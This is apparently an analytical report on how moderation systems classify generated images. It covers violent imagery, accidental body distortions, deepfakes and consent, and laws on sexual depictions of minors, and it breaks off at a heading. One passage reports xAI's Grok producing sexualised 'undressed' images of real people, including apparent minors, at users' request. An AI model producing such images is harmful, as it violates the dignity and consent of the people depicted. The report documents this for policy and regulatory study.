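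The fourth variable is glorification, which means presenting violence as admirable. Azure's text grades depend heavily on it, but Microsoft's list for violent pictures doesn't mention it. A picture can glorify violence without words, for example by showing soldiers grinning over a body in golden evening light. Lee and colleagues forbid pictures that celebrate graphic harm, and *SafeEditor* (2025), a system for repairing unsafe pictures after generation, forbids the glorification of terrorism. A classifier has to infer approval from the composition, which is much harder than detecting blood.

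*ShieldGemma 2* (2025), which describes a Google image classifier, combines several of these variables in one rule against "shocking, sensational, or gratuitous violence". Whether violence is gratuitous depends on why somebody is showing it, so the same image of a wound could be acceptable in one setting but not another.

The next table applies the Azure and Hive definitions literally to five harder pictures.

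| Picture | Azure | Hive |
|---|---|---|
| Dead civilian in a street after an air strike, with little blood | Low, medium or high | Human corpse, a little bloody |
| Horror-film actor with a convincing fatal throat wound | High, or low if it looks unreal | Human corpse, very bloody |
| Game art of a rifleman beside a bleeding corpse | Low | Animated gun, animated corpse, other blood |
| Surgeon's hands in an open abdomen | Safe | Other blood |
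| Raw whole turkey in a roasting tin | Safe, or medium if it counts as animal death | Animal abuse, read literally |

A picture of a dead civilian could get any of three grades on Azure because the grade depends on facts the picture may not show. Azure grades death in a historical setting as low, a death scene as medium, and a corpse from a war crime as high. Many policies also make exceptions for journalism. *SafeEditor* allows graphic violence in a journalistic context, and Microsoft's *Transparency Note* puts journalistic material in the safe grade as a general rule. Such exceptions usually exist because the public should see what happened. A generated picture of an air strike can't show what happened, and if people take it for a photograph, it spreads a false report. An exception written for war photography therefore shouldn't automatically cover generated pictures of war.

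Hive labels the horror film by its appearance. An actor made up as a corpse counts as a human corpse, and only obviously fake blood goes into "other blood". A horror film with obviously fake blood could therefore get milder labels than a more realistic one with the same plot. Two of the three labels Hive gives the game art are only for drawn or animated material, but the third, "other blood", also covers real animal and medical blood. A games company that allowed all three labels could still block photographs of human corpses, but it would also let through photographs of surgery.

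Azure rates images of surgery as safe and images of autopsies as medium severity, so a medical school that blocked medium and above could generate teaching images of surgery but not of autopsies. Lee and colleagues would allow both if the image is neutral and shows no more than the lesson needs.

Hive's animal-abuse class includes the "uncooked full or half body of an animal", which would cover a raw, plucked turkey. Another of Hive's entries exempts dead animals without blood or gore, so the two rules conflict. Hive also exempts steaks and cooked meat. A recipe site that used this class could therefore block photos of a raw turkey but allow photos of a roasted one.

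### Realism when every picture is synthetic

Azure, Hive and *SafeEditor* all treat at least some unrealistic violent pictures more leniently than realistic ones. But they must also handle real photographs, which leaves open whether realism should still raise severity when every picture is machine-generated.

The argument for treating photorealistic violence as more severe is that severity depends on a picture's effect on viewers, who often don't know where it came from. A photorealistic picture of children killed in a bombing can start a panic or a reprisal, while a woodcut of the same scene is unlikely to. Even viewers who know that a picture is synthetic may find a lifelike wound harder to look at than a drawn one.

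One argument against treating generated images more strictly when they look realistic is that they don't record a real death. A photograph of a real corpse can violate the dead person's dignity and hurt the family, which is a good reason to treat it more strictly than a drawing, but that reason doesn't apply to a generated picture, however lifelike. Giakoumoglou and colleagues also point out that unrealistic pictures can still cause distress, damage reputations and reinforce stereotypes. A disembowelled rabbit in the style of a children's cartoon might upset more children than a realistic one, because more children would watch it.

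Realism is also difficult to measure. Giakoumoglou and colleagues had annotators rate realism separately from violence, which they rated by how graphic a picture was and whether it seemed intended to depict or promote violence. Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.85 for violence and 0.46 for realism. About two-thirds of the pictures contained no violence, which probably made violence easier to agree on, but the gap is still a reason not to combine the two ratings. If two annotators gave the same gore grade for 90% of pictures and the same realism rating for 65%, and the two kinds of disagreement were independent, they would agree on both for only 59% of pictures (0.90 × 0.65).

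Treating unrealistic pictures as less harmful would also change how safe a generator looks. When Giakoumoglou and colleagues asked for gore, 98% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 contained violence, compared with 94% for FLUX.1-dev. But across all kinds of harm, annotators found only 1.7% of Stable Diffusion's harmful pictures clearly realistic, compared with 30.9% of FLUX's. If unrealistic pictures counted for little enough, Stable Diffusion would look much safer, mainly because it is worse at imitating photographs. Someone worried about fake atrocities would accept that result, since unconvincing fakes do less damage, but it would not satisfy someone who wants to keep gore away from children.

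A news platform and a children's app need to guard against different harms, so a single severity grade can't serve both. Recording realism as a separate label works better. The news platform could then act on realistic violence as possible deception, and the children's app could ignore the realism label and block gore in any style.

### Distorted bodies that nobody asked for

Suppose a mother asks an image generator for a picture of a girl blowing out birthday candles. It returns a girl with two mouths, one half melted into her cheek, and fingers that merge with the cake. The request was innocent and the picture shows no violence or wounds, but it could frighten the child it was made for.

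Most of the taxonomies above have no label for malformed bodies generated by accident. The "Visually Disturbing" category that AWS (2023) listed for its image-analysis service contained corpses, emaciated bodies, hangings, air crashes and explosions, but no malformed bodies. *SafeEditor* has a category for shocking pictures, defined as imagery that "aims to disgust, provoke revulsion, or shock viewers", but the birthday picture wasn't meant to disgust anyone. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* comes closer, because misplaced or distorted body parts account for 17% of the reasons in its "other disturbing" subcategory. But that dataset was built from risky prompts, so it can't be used to estimate how often innocent prompts produce disturbing images.

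Researchers who study image quality do label such failures. *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) lists distorted faces and missing or additional body parts as artifacts, or visible errors. In *Detecting Human Artifacts from Text-to-Image Models* (2024), annotators drew boxes around errors in pictures from four generators, including DALL-E 3 and Midjourney. They divided the body into face, torso, arms, hands, legs and feet, with 12 classes for parts that were missing or extra, such as a third arm.

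Both papers exempt anything the prompt asked for, so an annotator needs to see the prompt as well as the image. A girl with two mouths is an error if the prompt asked for a birthday picture, but not if it asked for a horror film poster. Neither paper rates how upsetting an error is. The first lists a melted face alongside misshapen furniture and misspelled words. A developer who wanted to filter out disturbing errors without discarding every image with a crooked chair would need a distress rating in addition to the artifact label.

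The exemption also creates a problem for pictures of disabled people. If a user asks for "a swimmer" and the generator draws a convincing swimmer with one arm, a literal annotator would mark an error because the prompt didn't specify a missing arm. Training a generator to avoid such errors could teach it to draw amputees only on request. A guideline could prevent this by having annotators judge whether a person could have such a body, not whether it has the usual number of parts.

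## Likenesses of real people and deepfakes

The same generated picture can be harmless or harmful depending on who it shows and whether she consented. Suppose an image generator produces a photorealistic picture of a woman in a black swimsuit drinking a can of iced tea. If she doesn't exist, or is an actress who signed a contract for it, the picture is an ordinary advert. If she is a nurse whose former boyfriend uploaded a photograph of her in uniform and asked the generator to put her in a swimsuit, the picture sexualises her without her consent. If she is a health minister who says she spent that afternoon in a crisis meeting, it looks like proof that she lied.

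The harm depends on who the picture shows, whether that person consented to it, and what viewers believe about it. A classifier can't determine any of these from the picture alone. Identifying the person requires comparing the face with a reference picture, and no company has, or should have, reference pictures of everyone. Consent can cover one use and exclude another, and a person can withdraw it after the picture is made. What viewers believe depends on the caption, the account that posted the picture, and what they already know about the person or events shown.

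Outside facts matter in other categories too, as with the Nazi uniform in a museum. But a filter can pick out every picture that contains a swastika and then check the setting. A filter for likenesses has no such symbol to look for, since any picture with a face might show a real person who objects. The request sometimes helps. An uploaded photograph with the instruction "put her in a swimsuit" shows that the user is altering a picture of somebody, though she may be the user herself.

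### Defamation and impersonation in text

Some harms in text also depend on outside facts. For example, "The minister took a bribe" could be defamation or good journalism depending on whether it is true, which a moderator can't tell from the sentence alone.

Harmful pictures of real people can be harder to detect than defamatory text. The text usually names its target, so a program can search for the name, but a picture can identify someone to people who know them without naming them. A fake nude can also humiliate someone even if every viewer knows it is fake, whereas defamation depends on a false claim, and a reader who knows the claim is false has little reason to think worse of the person.

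Impersonation in text relies on a claimed identity, such as the name at the bottom of an email, and a careful reader can check the sender's address. A cloned face or voice is more convincing because people normally treat a person's face or voice as proof of identity. IBTimes UK's *Why Does Owning Your Own Face Need a Law?* describes a Hong Kong case in which fraudsters imitated company executives in a video conference and persuaded an employee to transfer about HK$200 million (£20 million).

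### Four wrongs

People use "deepfake" for pictures that do quite different wrongs. Consent removes some of them, and a label removes others.

| Wrong | What happens | Does consent remove it? | Does a clear "AI-generated" label remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate imagery without consent | A picture shows a real person nude or in a sexual scene without her agreement | Yes | No |
| Deception about events | Viewers come to believe that a real person did or said something she didn't | No | Mostly |
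| Commercial use of a likeness | Somebody advertises or sells things with a person's face, body or voice without permission | Yes | No, though it may prevent a false endorsement |
| Ridicule | A picture humiliates a real person, without sexual content or a false claim | Yes | No |

A deepfake can deceive viewers even if the person depicted consented to it. A minister might approve a fake video of herself pulling a child out of a flood, but voters who believed it would still be misled about her. Labeling the video as fake removes most of the deception, unless someone crops the label out.

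Ridicule differs from the other harms because a lack of consent doesn't make it wrong. Politicians rarely agree to be caricatured, and requiring their consent would end political cartoons. Whether ridicule is acceptable depends more on the target's power and what the picture mocks than on consent.

French law separates the first two wrongs in much the same way. According to Darik News' *Дания въвежда закон за защита на лицата и гласовете на хората*, which cites Euronews, France forbids sharing an AI-generated picture or recording of someone without their consent unless it is obvious or stated that the content is AI-generated. Separate rules forbid sexual deepfakes made or shared without consent, even if they are labelled.

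A single fake picture can cause several kinds of harm at once. Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* reports that Giorgia Meloni, Italy's prime minister, said some of her opponents had passed off fake pictures of her in lingerie as real. Labeling the pictures as fake would have dealt with the deception, but they would still have shown her in lingerie.

### Public figures, privacy and forgery as categories

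Annotators can apply the public-figure categories in T2ISafety and T2I-RiskyPrompt fairly easily, because they can recognise people such as Vladimir Putin. But these categories are based on whether the person shown is famous rather than whether the image is harmful, so they don't cover harm to a private person, such as a nurse.

T2ISafety places its public figures category under privacy, which fits deepfakes badly. A fake picture of a politician at a rally reveals nothing private, and even a fake nude doesn't reveal the person's body, because the generator invented it. If annotators took privacy to mean the exposure of true information, they would have a reason to mark the most damaging pictures as safe.

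The forgery and legal rights categories in *UniSAFE* match deception and commercial use quite well. But forgery poorly describes an intimate picture that is labeled as generated, because nobody is passing it off as real.

A general ban on sexual content can catch that picture without anyone asking about consent. Consent then only comes into question for milder pictures, such as the nurse in her swimsuit, if a service blocks all nudity, but for every explicit picture if it allows adult content. OpenAI's moderation tool, Azure's four harm categories and Hive's sexual classes have no label for whether the person consented.

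A dataset could instead record separately whether the picture shows an identifiable person, what evidence supports that (a name in the prompt, an uploaded photograph, an annotator who recognised the face), and whether consent is documented, refused or unknown. Consent would probably be unknown for most entries. This is less satisfying than a safe/unsafe label, but it would stop researchers from treating a guess about consent as something an annotator saw.

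### Opt-outs and opt-ins at OpenAI

OpenAI designed its image generator DALL-E 3 to decline requests that named a public figure. In March 2025, when it added image generation to GPT-4o, it stopped blocking adult public figures as a group and let those who objected opt out. It kept its other rules, such as the one against erotic content. An opt-out leaves it to the people depicted to find out that it exists and request it, and it works only if the filter can recognise them.

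For the Sora app, which OpenAI launched in September 2025, it chose the opposite default. Users who wanted to appear in videos went through these steps:

1. The user made a short video and audio recording of herself in the app, which OpenAI used to verify her identity and capture her likeness.
2. She decided who could use the likeness, for example only herself or a group of friends.
3. She could see every video that included it, even other people's drafts, and could delete them.
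4. She could withdraw permission at any time.

The app was meant to block public figures who hadn't enrolled, and at launch it restricted uploads of photographs that showed realistic people. Enrolment gives a program a record of consent to check, since consent isn't visible in a picture. This works best for people who enrol. To protect everyone else, the system still has to detect that a video shows a real person who isn't in its records. Soon after the launch, users made videos with the face and voice of the actor Bryan Cranston, who hadn't opted in. OpenAI expressed regret and strengthened its safeguards that October.

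The opt-in rule also left out historical figures at first. OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. in October 2025 at his estate's request, after users had made disrespectful ones, and said that other estates could also ask to opt out.

Enrolment does little to prevent deception. A user who lets her friends use her likeness hasn't approved each video they make, and strangers who see a video outside the app don't know what she agreed to.

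### The Grok "undressing" affair

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Users needed only a picture and a few words, and Grok's account posted the results on X.

AI Forensics, a research group, examined pictures from a set of 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that 53% showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people presented as women. Google's Gemini model recognised public figures in 6% of the pictures. There were more than 350 of these figures, about a third of them political. The other 94% of the pictures may include many private people, whom Gemini could not have recognised.

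Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, gives another widely quoted number, writing that users generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated the figure from a sample of 20,000 pictures. It estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised pictures in 11 days, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. The true number could be lower or higher, and the group counted sexualised pictures, a broader category than the legal definition of child sexual abuse images.

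Both studies counted what was visible, so neither shows how many of the adults had consented. Some of the pictures may have shown the users or people who don't exist. The counts also leave out fully clothed victims, such as a woman whom Grok put in a humiliating scene.

Within days, the European Commission's spokesman called the pictures illegal, French ministers complained to prosecutors and India's government demanded an explanation, according to UNN's *European Commission and UK demand explanations from X over AI-generated sexualized images*. The Commission then ordered X to keep its documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*.

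Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. X met the deadline, according to *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026), and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. X then announced measures to stop users from editing photographs into explicit pictures. *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, reports that on 15 January Ofcom called the measures a "welcome development" but continued its investigation. The UK's data protection regulator also opened an investigation.

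Ofcom decided on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. The Online Safety Act covers several kinds of services, including those where users can encounter one another's content, but not every chatbot. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom therefore couldn't investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images. If Grok made the same picture of the nurse in a reply on X and in a private chat in its own app, Ofcom could act only on the one on X.

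In February, Ofcom also announced that its researchers would test X and Grok with their own accounts. It narrowed the case on 14 October, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). Investigators had found that some unverified accounts could reach age-restricted pornography on X. X had fixed this fault, which was not directly related to Grok. Ofcom then set aside the part of the case about duties that specifically protect children from harmful content, without making a finding, to concentrate on illegal content. The page records no decision on illegal content either. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

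The Commission's own investigation, under the EU's Digital Services Act, was also undecided when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December. That law requires large platforms to assess the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that none of X's three published annual reports assessed Grok. One assessed the spread of child sexual abuse material and rated it a "low risk item". She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. That seems right for the version that replies to posts on X, whether or not it also holds for the standalone app.

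### The law in December 2026

The three measures in the table regulate different conduct, so a single picture can be lawful to make and unlawful to publish.

| | TAKE IT DOWN Act (US) | AI Act ban (EU) | Bill L 49 (Denmark) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Publishing, or threatening to publish | Supplying an AI system, or using one for this purpose | Making an imitation available to the public |
| Material | Intimate pictures, real or fake | Intimate or sexually explicit material, and CSAM | Imitations of a person's appearance, voice or movements |
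| Standard for fakes of adults | Indistinguishable from authentic | Realistic | Realistic |
| Status | In force | Applies from 2 December 2026 | In committee after a first reading on 22 October |

In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act became law in May 2025. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate pictures of someone without their consent, though for pictures of adults it excludes matters of public concern. Platforms that mainly host users' content had until 19 May 2026 to set up a way for people to report such pictures. Anyone who reports a picture of themselves must identify it and state in good faith that they didn't consent to its publication. The platform then has 48 hours to take it down and must make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the platforms' duties.

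A platform can't observe whether the person depicted consented, so the Act has it rely largely on that person's word. Victims therefore don't have to prove that they never agreed, which would often be impossible. But someone can also file a false report against a lawful picture, and because the platform has only two days to decide, deleting the picture is usually the safer choice for it.

**United Kingdom.** Darik News reports that creating or requesting an intimate deepfake without consent became an offence in England and Wales in February 2026, so the law there covers pictures that are never posted. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (October 2026) guides police on new offences that cover the tools themselves. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann et al., 2026) reports that UK rules now require platforms to remove non-consensual intimate deepfakes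 within 48 hours, whereas EU law sets no fixed deadline.

**European Union.** The EU's new ban applies to AI systems rather than individual pictures. According to the wording quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), it covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexually explicit activities, without their "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". A permission like Sora's, which lets friends use a likeness in whatever they make, would probably not be specific enough.

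A provider breaks the rule if such pictures are the system's purpose, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A general-purpose generator can therefore fall under the ban too. A user breaks the rule only by using the system to make such pictures. Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission also sent Google, Apple and Meta questions about "nudification" apps on their services, according to its announcement *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

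Those guidelines will need to clarify two parts of the wording. The first is the term "intimate parts". A woman in a bikini arguably isn't showing any, so many of the pictures in minimal attire that AI Forensics counted could fall outside the ban. A picture of a woman without her headscarf may be a serious violation if she always wears one in public, but she has little in the ban's wording to rely on. The second is an exception for edits that neither increase the exposure of intimate parts nor alter the nature of a sexual act. Read literally, it might exempt somebody who pastes a colleague's face onto an existing pornographic film, because the film is as explicit as before. A court could avoid that result by treating the new film as generated material.

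The EU relies on labels to address deception. Its rules have required them on deepfakes since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

**Denmark.** The Danish bill is the broadest of the three because it covers imitations with no sexual content. IBTimes UK reports that it would forbid publishing realistic imitations of identifiable people without consent. The protection would last for 50 years after death. The publisher would have to show that the person agreed. Victims could sue for compensation and removal, but the bill creates no new criminal penalty for breaching this provision, and it doesn't cover pictures that stay private. The government wants it to take effect in January 2027 if parliament approves it.

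### Satire, the dead, lookalikes and private people

Denmark's bill exempts satire, parody and political criticism unless the imitation is misinformation that seriously endangers other people's rights or essential interests. According to BolNews' *Denmark to Ban AI Deepfakes for Privacy Protection*, Zenia Stampe, the culture minister behind the bill, told reporters that somebody had turned her profile photograph into a video of her speaking, and that it felt intrusive even though it was labelled as satire. She acknowledged that the line between protected satire and dangerous misinformation is hard to draw and that courts would have to draw it.

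A sexual picture is a clearer case. Someone who makes a photorealistic nude of a prime minister to mock her policies still needs her consent, and the EU ban, as Jarovsky quotes it, has no exception for satire. The ban wouldn't apply to a crude cartoon of the same scene, because the cartoon isn't realistic.

Dead public figures can't consent, so either an estate has to decide for them or a rule has to set an end date for protection. The two approaches can conflict. Martin Luther King Jr. died in 1968, so under Denmark's 50-year rule his protection would have ended at the end of 2018, yet OpenAI stopped making videos of him in 2025 because his estate asked. An end date makes sense for commercial use and perhaps for ridicule, but less so for deception, since a convincing fake speech by King could mislead students about history however long ago he died.

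A rule based on resemblance alone would cover almost every photorealistic nude of a fictional woman, because almost any invented face resembles some real person. If a face-matching program wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million, an invented face compared with all 8 billion people would match about 8,000 of them.

The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* describes an earlier proposal to ban sexual pictures that "resemble an identifiable real person", while the final EU text refers to material "of" such a person. The final wording seems to exclude chance resemblance, but it doesn't settle what happens when a user describes an actress feature by feature without naming her. The same question came up with voices in 2024, when Scarlett Johansson objected that one of ChatGPT's voices sounded like her and OpenAI replied that it had recorded a different actress. Whose voice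 OpenAI recorded matters little for deception and false endorsement if listeners think they are hearing Johansson.

**Private people.** Filters for public figures protect the people who are easiest to recognise and to study. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They report that one in six women members was depicted in deepfake pornography or "associated with" it, but the search found live manipulated pictures of only eight members, all women, or about 3% of the women in the parliament. Many of the other results were pages advertising a "nudifier" app beside a politician's name, or old search entries for pages that may never have contained a picture.

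Nobody could run that search for the nurse unless whoever posted her picture had added her name. The same applies to the schoolboy whose classmates put him in a dress, because only people who know him can recognise the harm.

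## Sexual depictions of minors

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of a minor, as defined by local law. Most companies ban it outright. A service can allow an adult nude in a museum or on a site for adults, but a child can't consent to a sexual picture, and no audience makes one acceptable. Possession is also a crime in many countries. Severity grades are of little use in a filter here because every grade leads to the same decision.

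Company bans tend to cover more than the law does. Google Cloud forbids any content that "relates to child sexual abuse or exploitation". Read literally, the ban covers an illustration for a leaflet telling children whom they can talk to about abuse.

Courts still need to grade the material, because a sentence has to reflect how serious the offence was. Sentencing guidelines in England and Wales sort images into Categories A, B and C, with A the most serious. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds CSAM online and gets it removed, uses the same categories. It placed 65% of AI-generated videos and 33% of AI-generated images in Category A, according to the Home Office's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

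The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the US reporting system for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Its *2025 CyberTipline Report* uses the label "exploitative" for pictures of identified child victims that may not themselves meet the legal definition of CSAM. An analyst can't assign this label from the picture alone, because it depends on who the child is.

### A generated person has no age

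A rule about people under 18, such as OpenAI's text-only category for minors, needs a way to establish a person's age. A story can state a character's age, and a person in a photograph has a date of birth. A person invented by an image generator has neither, so the rule has to use apparent age.

The UK's Protection of Children Act 1978 covers pseudo-photographs, which are images that appear to be photographs, however they were made. A pseudo-photograph counts as showing a child if that is the predominant impression it gives, even if some of the person's physical characteristics are those of an adult. Specifying an adult age in the prompt therefore doesn't settle whether the image counts as showing a child.

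Some adults look younger than 18, so a rule based on appearance can cover pictures of adults. The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse lets member states exempt pictures of a person who looked like a child but was an adult when the picture was made. That exemption makes no sense for a generated person, who has no actual age.

Two careful annotators could also disagree about whether someone looks 17 or 19, and no document could show which was right. A service can reduce the risk by blocking sexual pictures of anyone who might look under 25, for example. Misjudging an age near 25 matters less than misjudging one near 18, but this rule also blocks many pictures of adults.

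### Real, photorealistic and drawn children in the law

The table simplifies three sets of rules on sexual pictures of minors.

| Picture | US federal law | England and Wales | EU directive of 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of real abuse | Illegal, even to possess at home | Illegal | Illegal |
| Innocent photograph of a real child, altered | Illegal by statute | Illegal | Illegal if realistic |
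| Photorealistic, no real child | Illegal to make or share if obscene; possession at home is contested | Illegal, even to possess | Illegal, but states may exempt private use |
| Drawing or cartoon | Same as the row above | Illegal to possess if it meets a stricter test | Not covered unless realistic |

**United States.** The constitutional limits depend largely on whether making the picture harmed a child. LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the text of an appeal court's ruling, sets out the Supreme Court cases behind this:

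- In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the court held that a state can't punish someone merely for possessing obscene material at home.
- In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), it allowed states to ban the distribution of CSAM whether or not it is obscene, because production involves abuse and circulation adds to the harm.
- In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it allowed states to ban possession at home as well, in order to protect the victims.
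- In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), it struck down a federal ban on images that only appear to show a minor, because nobody had abused a child to make them. It left altered photographs of real children undecided but considered them closer to *Ferber*.

Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003. The Act narrowed the definition from images that appear to show a minor to computer images "indistinguishable from" those of a real minor, and excluded drawings from that test. It also allowed a defence if no actual minor was involved in production, except for altered pictures of an identifiable child. A separate offence in the Act covers any obscene image of a minor, including drawings, even if the child doesn't exist.

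Prosecutions over fully synthetic images therefore tend to depend on whether the images are obscene. Material is obscene if, by community standards, it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. This test is a poor basis for a labelling guideline because its result can vary between communities and it requires a judgment of the whole work.

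On 25 August 2026, the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the government couldn't prosecute Steven Anderegg for possessing obscene AI-generated images at home. The images showed no actual child. The judges had concerns about applying *Stanley* and *Free Speech Coalition* to such realistic images, but held that those cases bound them. According to Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026), one judge wrote separately that new guidance from the Supreme Court would help courts.

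The ruling covers only one defendant's possession at home and leaves in place the charges of production, distribution and transfer to a minor. It binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. The Eighth Circuit had rejected a related argument in 2025 in *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, holding that the Constitution doesn't protect obscene images, whether the children in them are real or fictional. That case concerned receiving drawn images, so the two rulings don't directly conflict.

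Neither case limits what a company can forbid, because the First Amendment restricts only the government. US companies must report suspected CSAM to NCMEC when they become aware of it.

**United Kingdom.** UK law gives more weight to what a picture looks like than to how it was made. It is a crime to make, possess or distribute an indecent pseudo-photograph of a child, and most photorealistic AI images count as pseudo-photographs. Drawings come under the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, which applies only if the image is pornographic, is also grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene, and shows content on a statutory list. A realistic picture can therefore be illegal when a drawing of the same scene is not.

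The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, possess or supply a program made or adapted for creating sexual images of minors, with a maximum sentence of five years. The Home Office says the offence targets offenders who adapt models for this purpose, not AI developers in general. The definition of these images includes drawings in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, but only photographs and pseudo-photographs in Scotland, so a model adapted solely for illegal drawings could fall under the offence in England but not in Scotland.

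The EU's 2011 directive requires member states to criminalise realistic images of children in sexual scenes. States may exempt images that their maker keeps for private use, if the maker used no existing abuse material to produce them and there is no risk that they will spread. This exemption resembles the result in *Anderegg*, but each national legislature can choose whether to adopt it.

EU lawmakers were still negotiating new criminal rules in March 2026, when IWF's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026) called on them to criminalise AI-generated CSAM in all its forms. IWF urged EU action again in October. The AI Act bans AI systems that produce CSAM, but it doesn't settle whether member states must punish someone for privately keeping a synthetic image.

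### Why public datasets leave the category empty

OpenAI tested Images 2.0 by deliberately generating prohibited images. Testers who used that method for sexual depictions of minors could commit a crime each time a prompt succeeded. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) explains that UK developers could be criminally liable for creating and possessing such material, even to test a model's safety.

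Labelling has the same problem, because an annotator has to view the picture, a second annotator has to view it before anyone can measure agreement, and publishing the dataset would distribute the picture. The *Anderegg* ruling does little to help researchers, because it protects possession in the home but not in a laboratory, and it leaves the distribution charges in place.

This helps explain why I2P, LlavaGuard, T2ISafety and T2I-RiskyPrompt have no separate category for minors. A generator's good results for gore or adult nudity are weak evidence about this category. Researchers can instead send written requests and record how often the system refuses them before it generates anything. That tests the prompt filter, but it can't show what the generator would produce if the filter failed, or whether the image filter would catch it.

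Some organisations can label the material lawfully. NCMEC's analysts labelled more than 14.6 million files in 2025, recording details such as the type of content and the child's estimated age range. They review a file at least three times before adding it to a list that NCMEC shares with companies. The *CyberTipline Report* gives no figure for how often the reviewers disagree, and outside researchers can't collect the pictures to measure this themselves. Public evidence about how consistently people apply the definition is therefore among the weakest for any category, although this category has the most serious consequences.

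The UK is creating an exception for testing. The 2026 Act lets the Secretary of State make regulations allowing approved organisations to possess image generators adapted for CSAM, for purposes such as testing what the generators can do. According to PublicTechnology, AI developers and child-protection organisations, including the IWF, could examine models.

Parliament's approval of the Act did not allow the tests to start, because the defence depends on further regulations. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but only certain provisions took effect on 29 June, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), an article by the law firm DWF. In late August, the official online text still marked the offence for image generators as not in force. A developer has no protection under the new scheme until the regulations apply and the government has authorised that developer.

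Even authorised testers couldn't publish the images. They could publish failure rates, which would be much better than leaving the category empty, but other researchers would have to trust the testers' labels.

### Hash matching

The main way to detect known material doesn't require a classifier. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin's *United States of America v. Peter Braun* notes that Microsoft and Google use hashes to detect suspected CSAM on their platforms. It works in three steps:

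1. Analysts confirm that a file is CSAM and add its hash to a list.
2. A company calculates the hash of each file it wants to check.
3. If the hash is on the list, the company has found a known file without anybody having to look at it again.

Changing a single pixel in an image completely changes its cryptographic hash. A perceptual hash changes only slightly when the image does, so it can still match a resized copy. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies.

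Hash matching suits material that circulates repeatedly. Of the 29.4 million images companies sent to NCMEC in 2025, only 13.9 million were unique. But the method can't detect a newly generated picture, because that picture isn't in any database of known images. The Home Office acknowledges the same limit for its border scans, which check devices against the UK's database. For an image generator, hash matching is therefore useful mainly for checking training data and pictures that users upload, and does little to check what the model produces.

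### Age estimation and combined classifiers

Detecting new pictures requires a classifier, and developers generally can't train one on the illegal material. A common substitute is to combine two classifiers that they can lawfully train, one that detects adult content and one that detects minors, and block any picture that both flag.

The second task can use an age estimator. Suppose its estimates follow a bell curve centred on the person's true age and are off by three years on average. The table shows how often it would treat people as minors at each of two cut-offs.

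| True age | Estimated under 18 | Estimated under 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 70% | 99% |
| 20 | 30% | 91% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 9% |

An estimated-age cut-off of 18 misses three in ten 16-year-olds. A cut-off of 25 misses only about one in a hundred but treats most 20-year-olds as minors. This trade-off may be reasonable for sexual content but bad for holiday photographs.

These error rates make sense only for real people. A generated person has no true age, so a developer can only compare the estimate with viewers' impressions of the person's age. If those impressions vary by several years, the estimate can't be much more reliable.

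Combining the classifiers adds errors. If each catches 90% of the pictures it should and their mistakes are independent, both will catch 81% of the pictures they should. Lowering both thresholds would raise that figure but also produce more false alarms. A photograph of a mother breastfeeding or a Renaissance painting of Venus and Cupid could trigger both classifiers, and the two scores wouldn't show whether they refer to the same person.

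The 81% is also an assumption. One classifier was trained on images of adults and the other on ordinary pictures of children, so both may perform worse on the material the filter is meant to catch. A developer without lawful access to that material can't measure how much worse they perform.

Google Cloud lists separate "Child" and "Sexual" filters, and applies both filters to prompts and to finished pictures. The "Child" filter can block all pictures of children when the request settings don't allow them. This avoids having to decide whether a picture of a child is sexual, but it also prevents a publisher from generating pictures of children for a schoolbook.

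### What the IWF and NCMEC figures count

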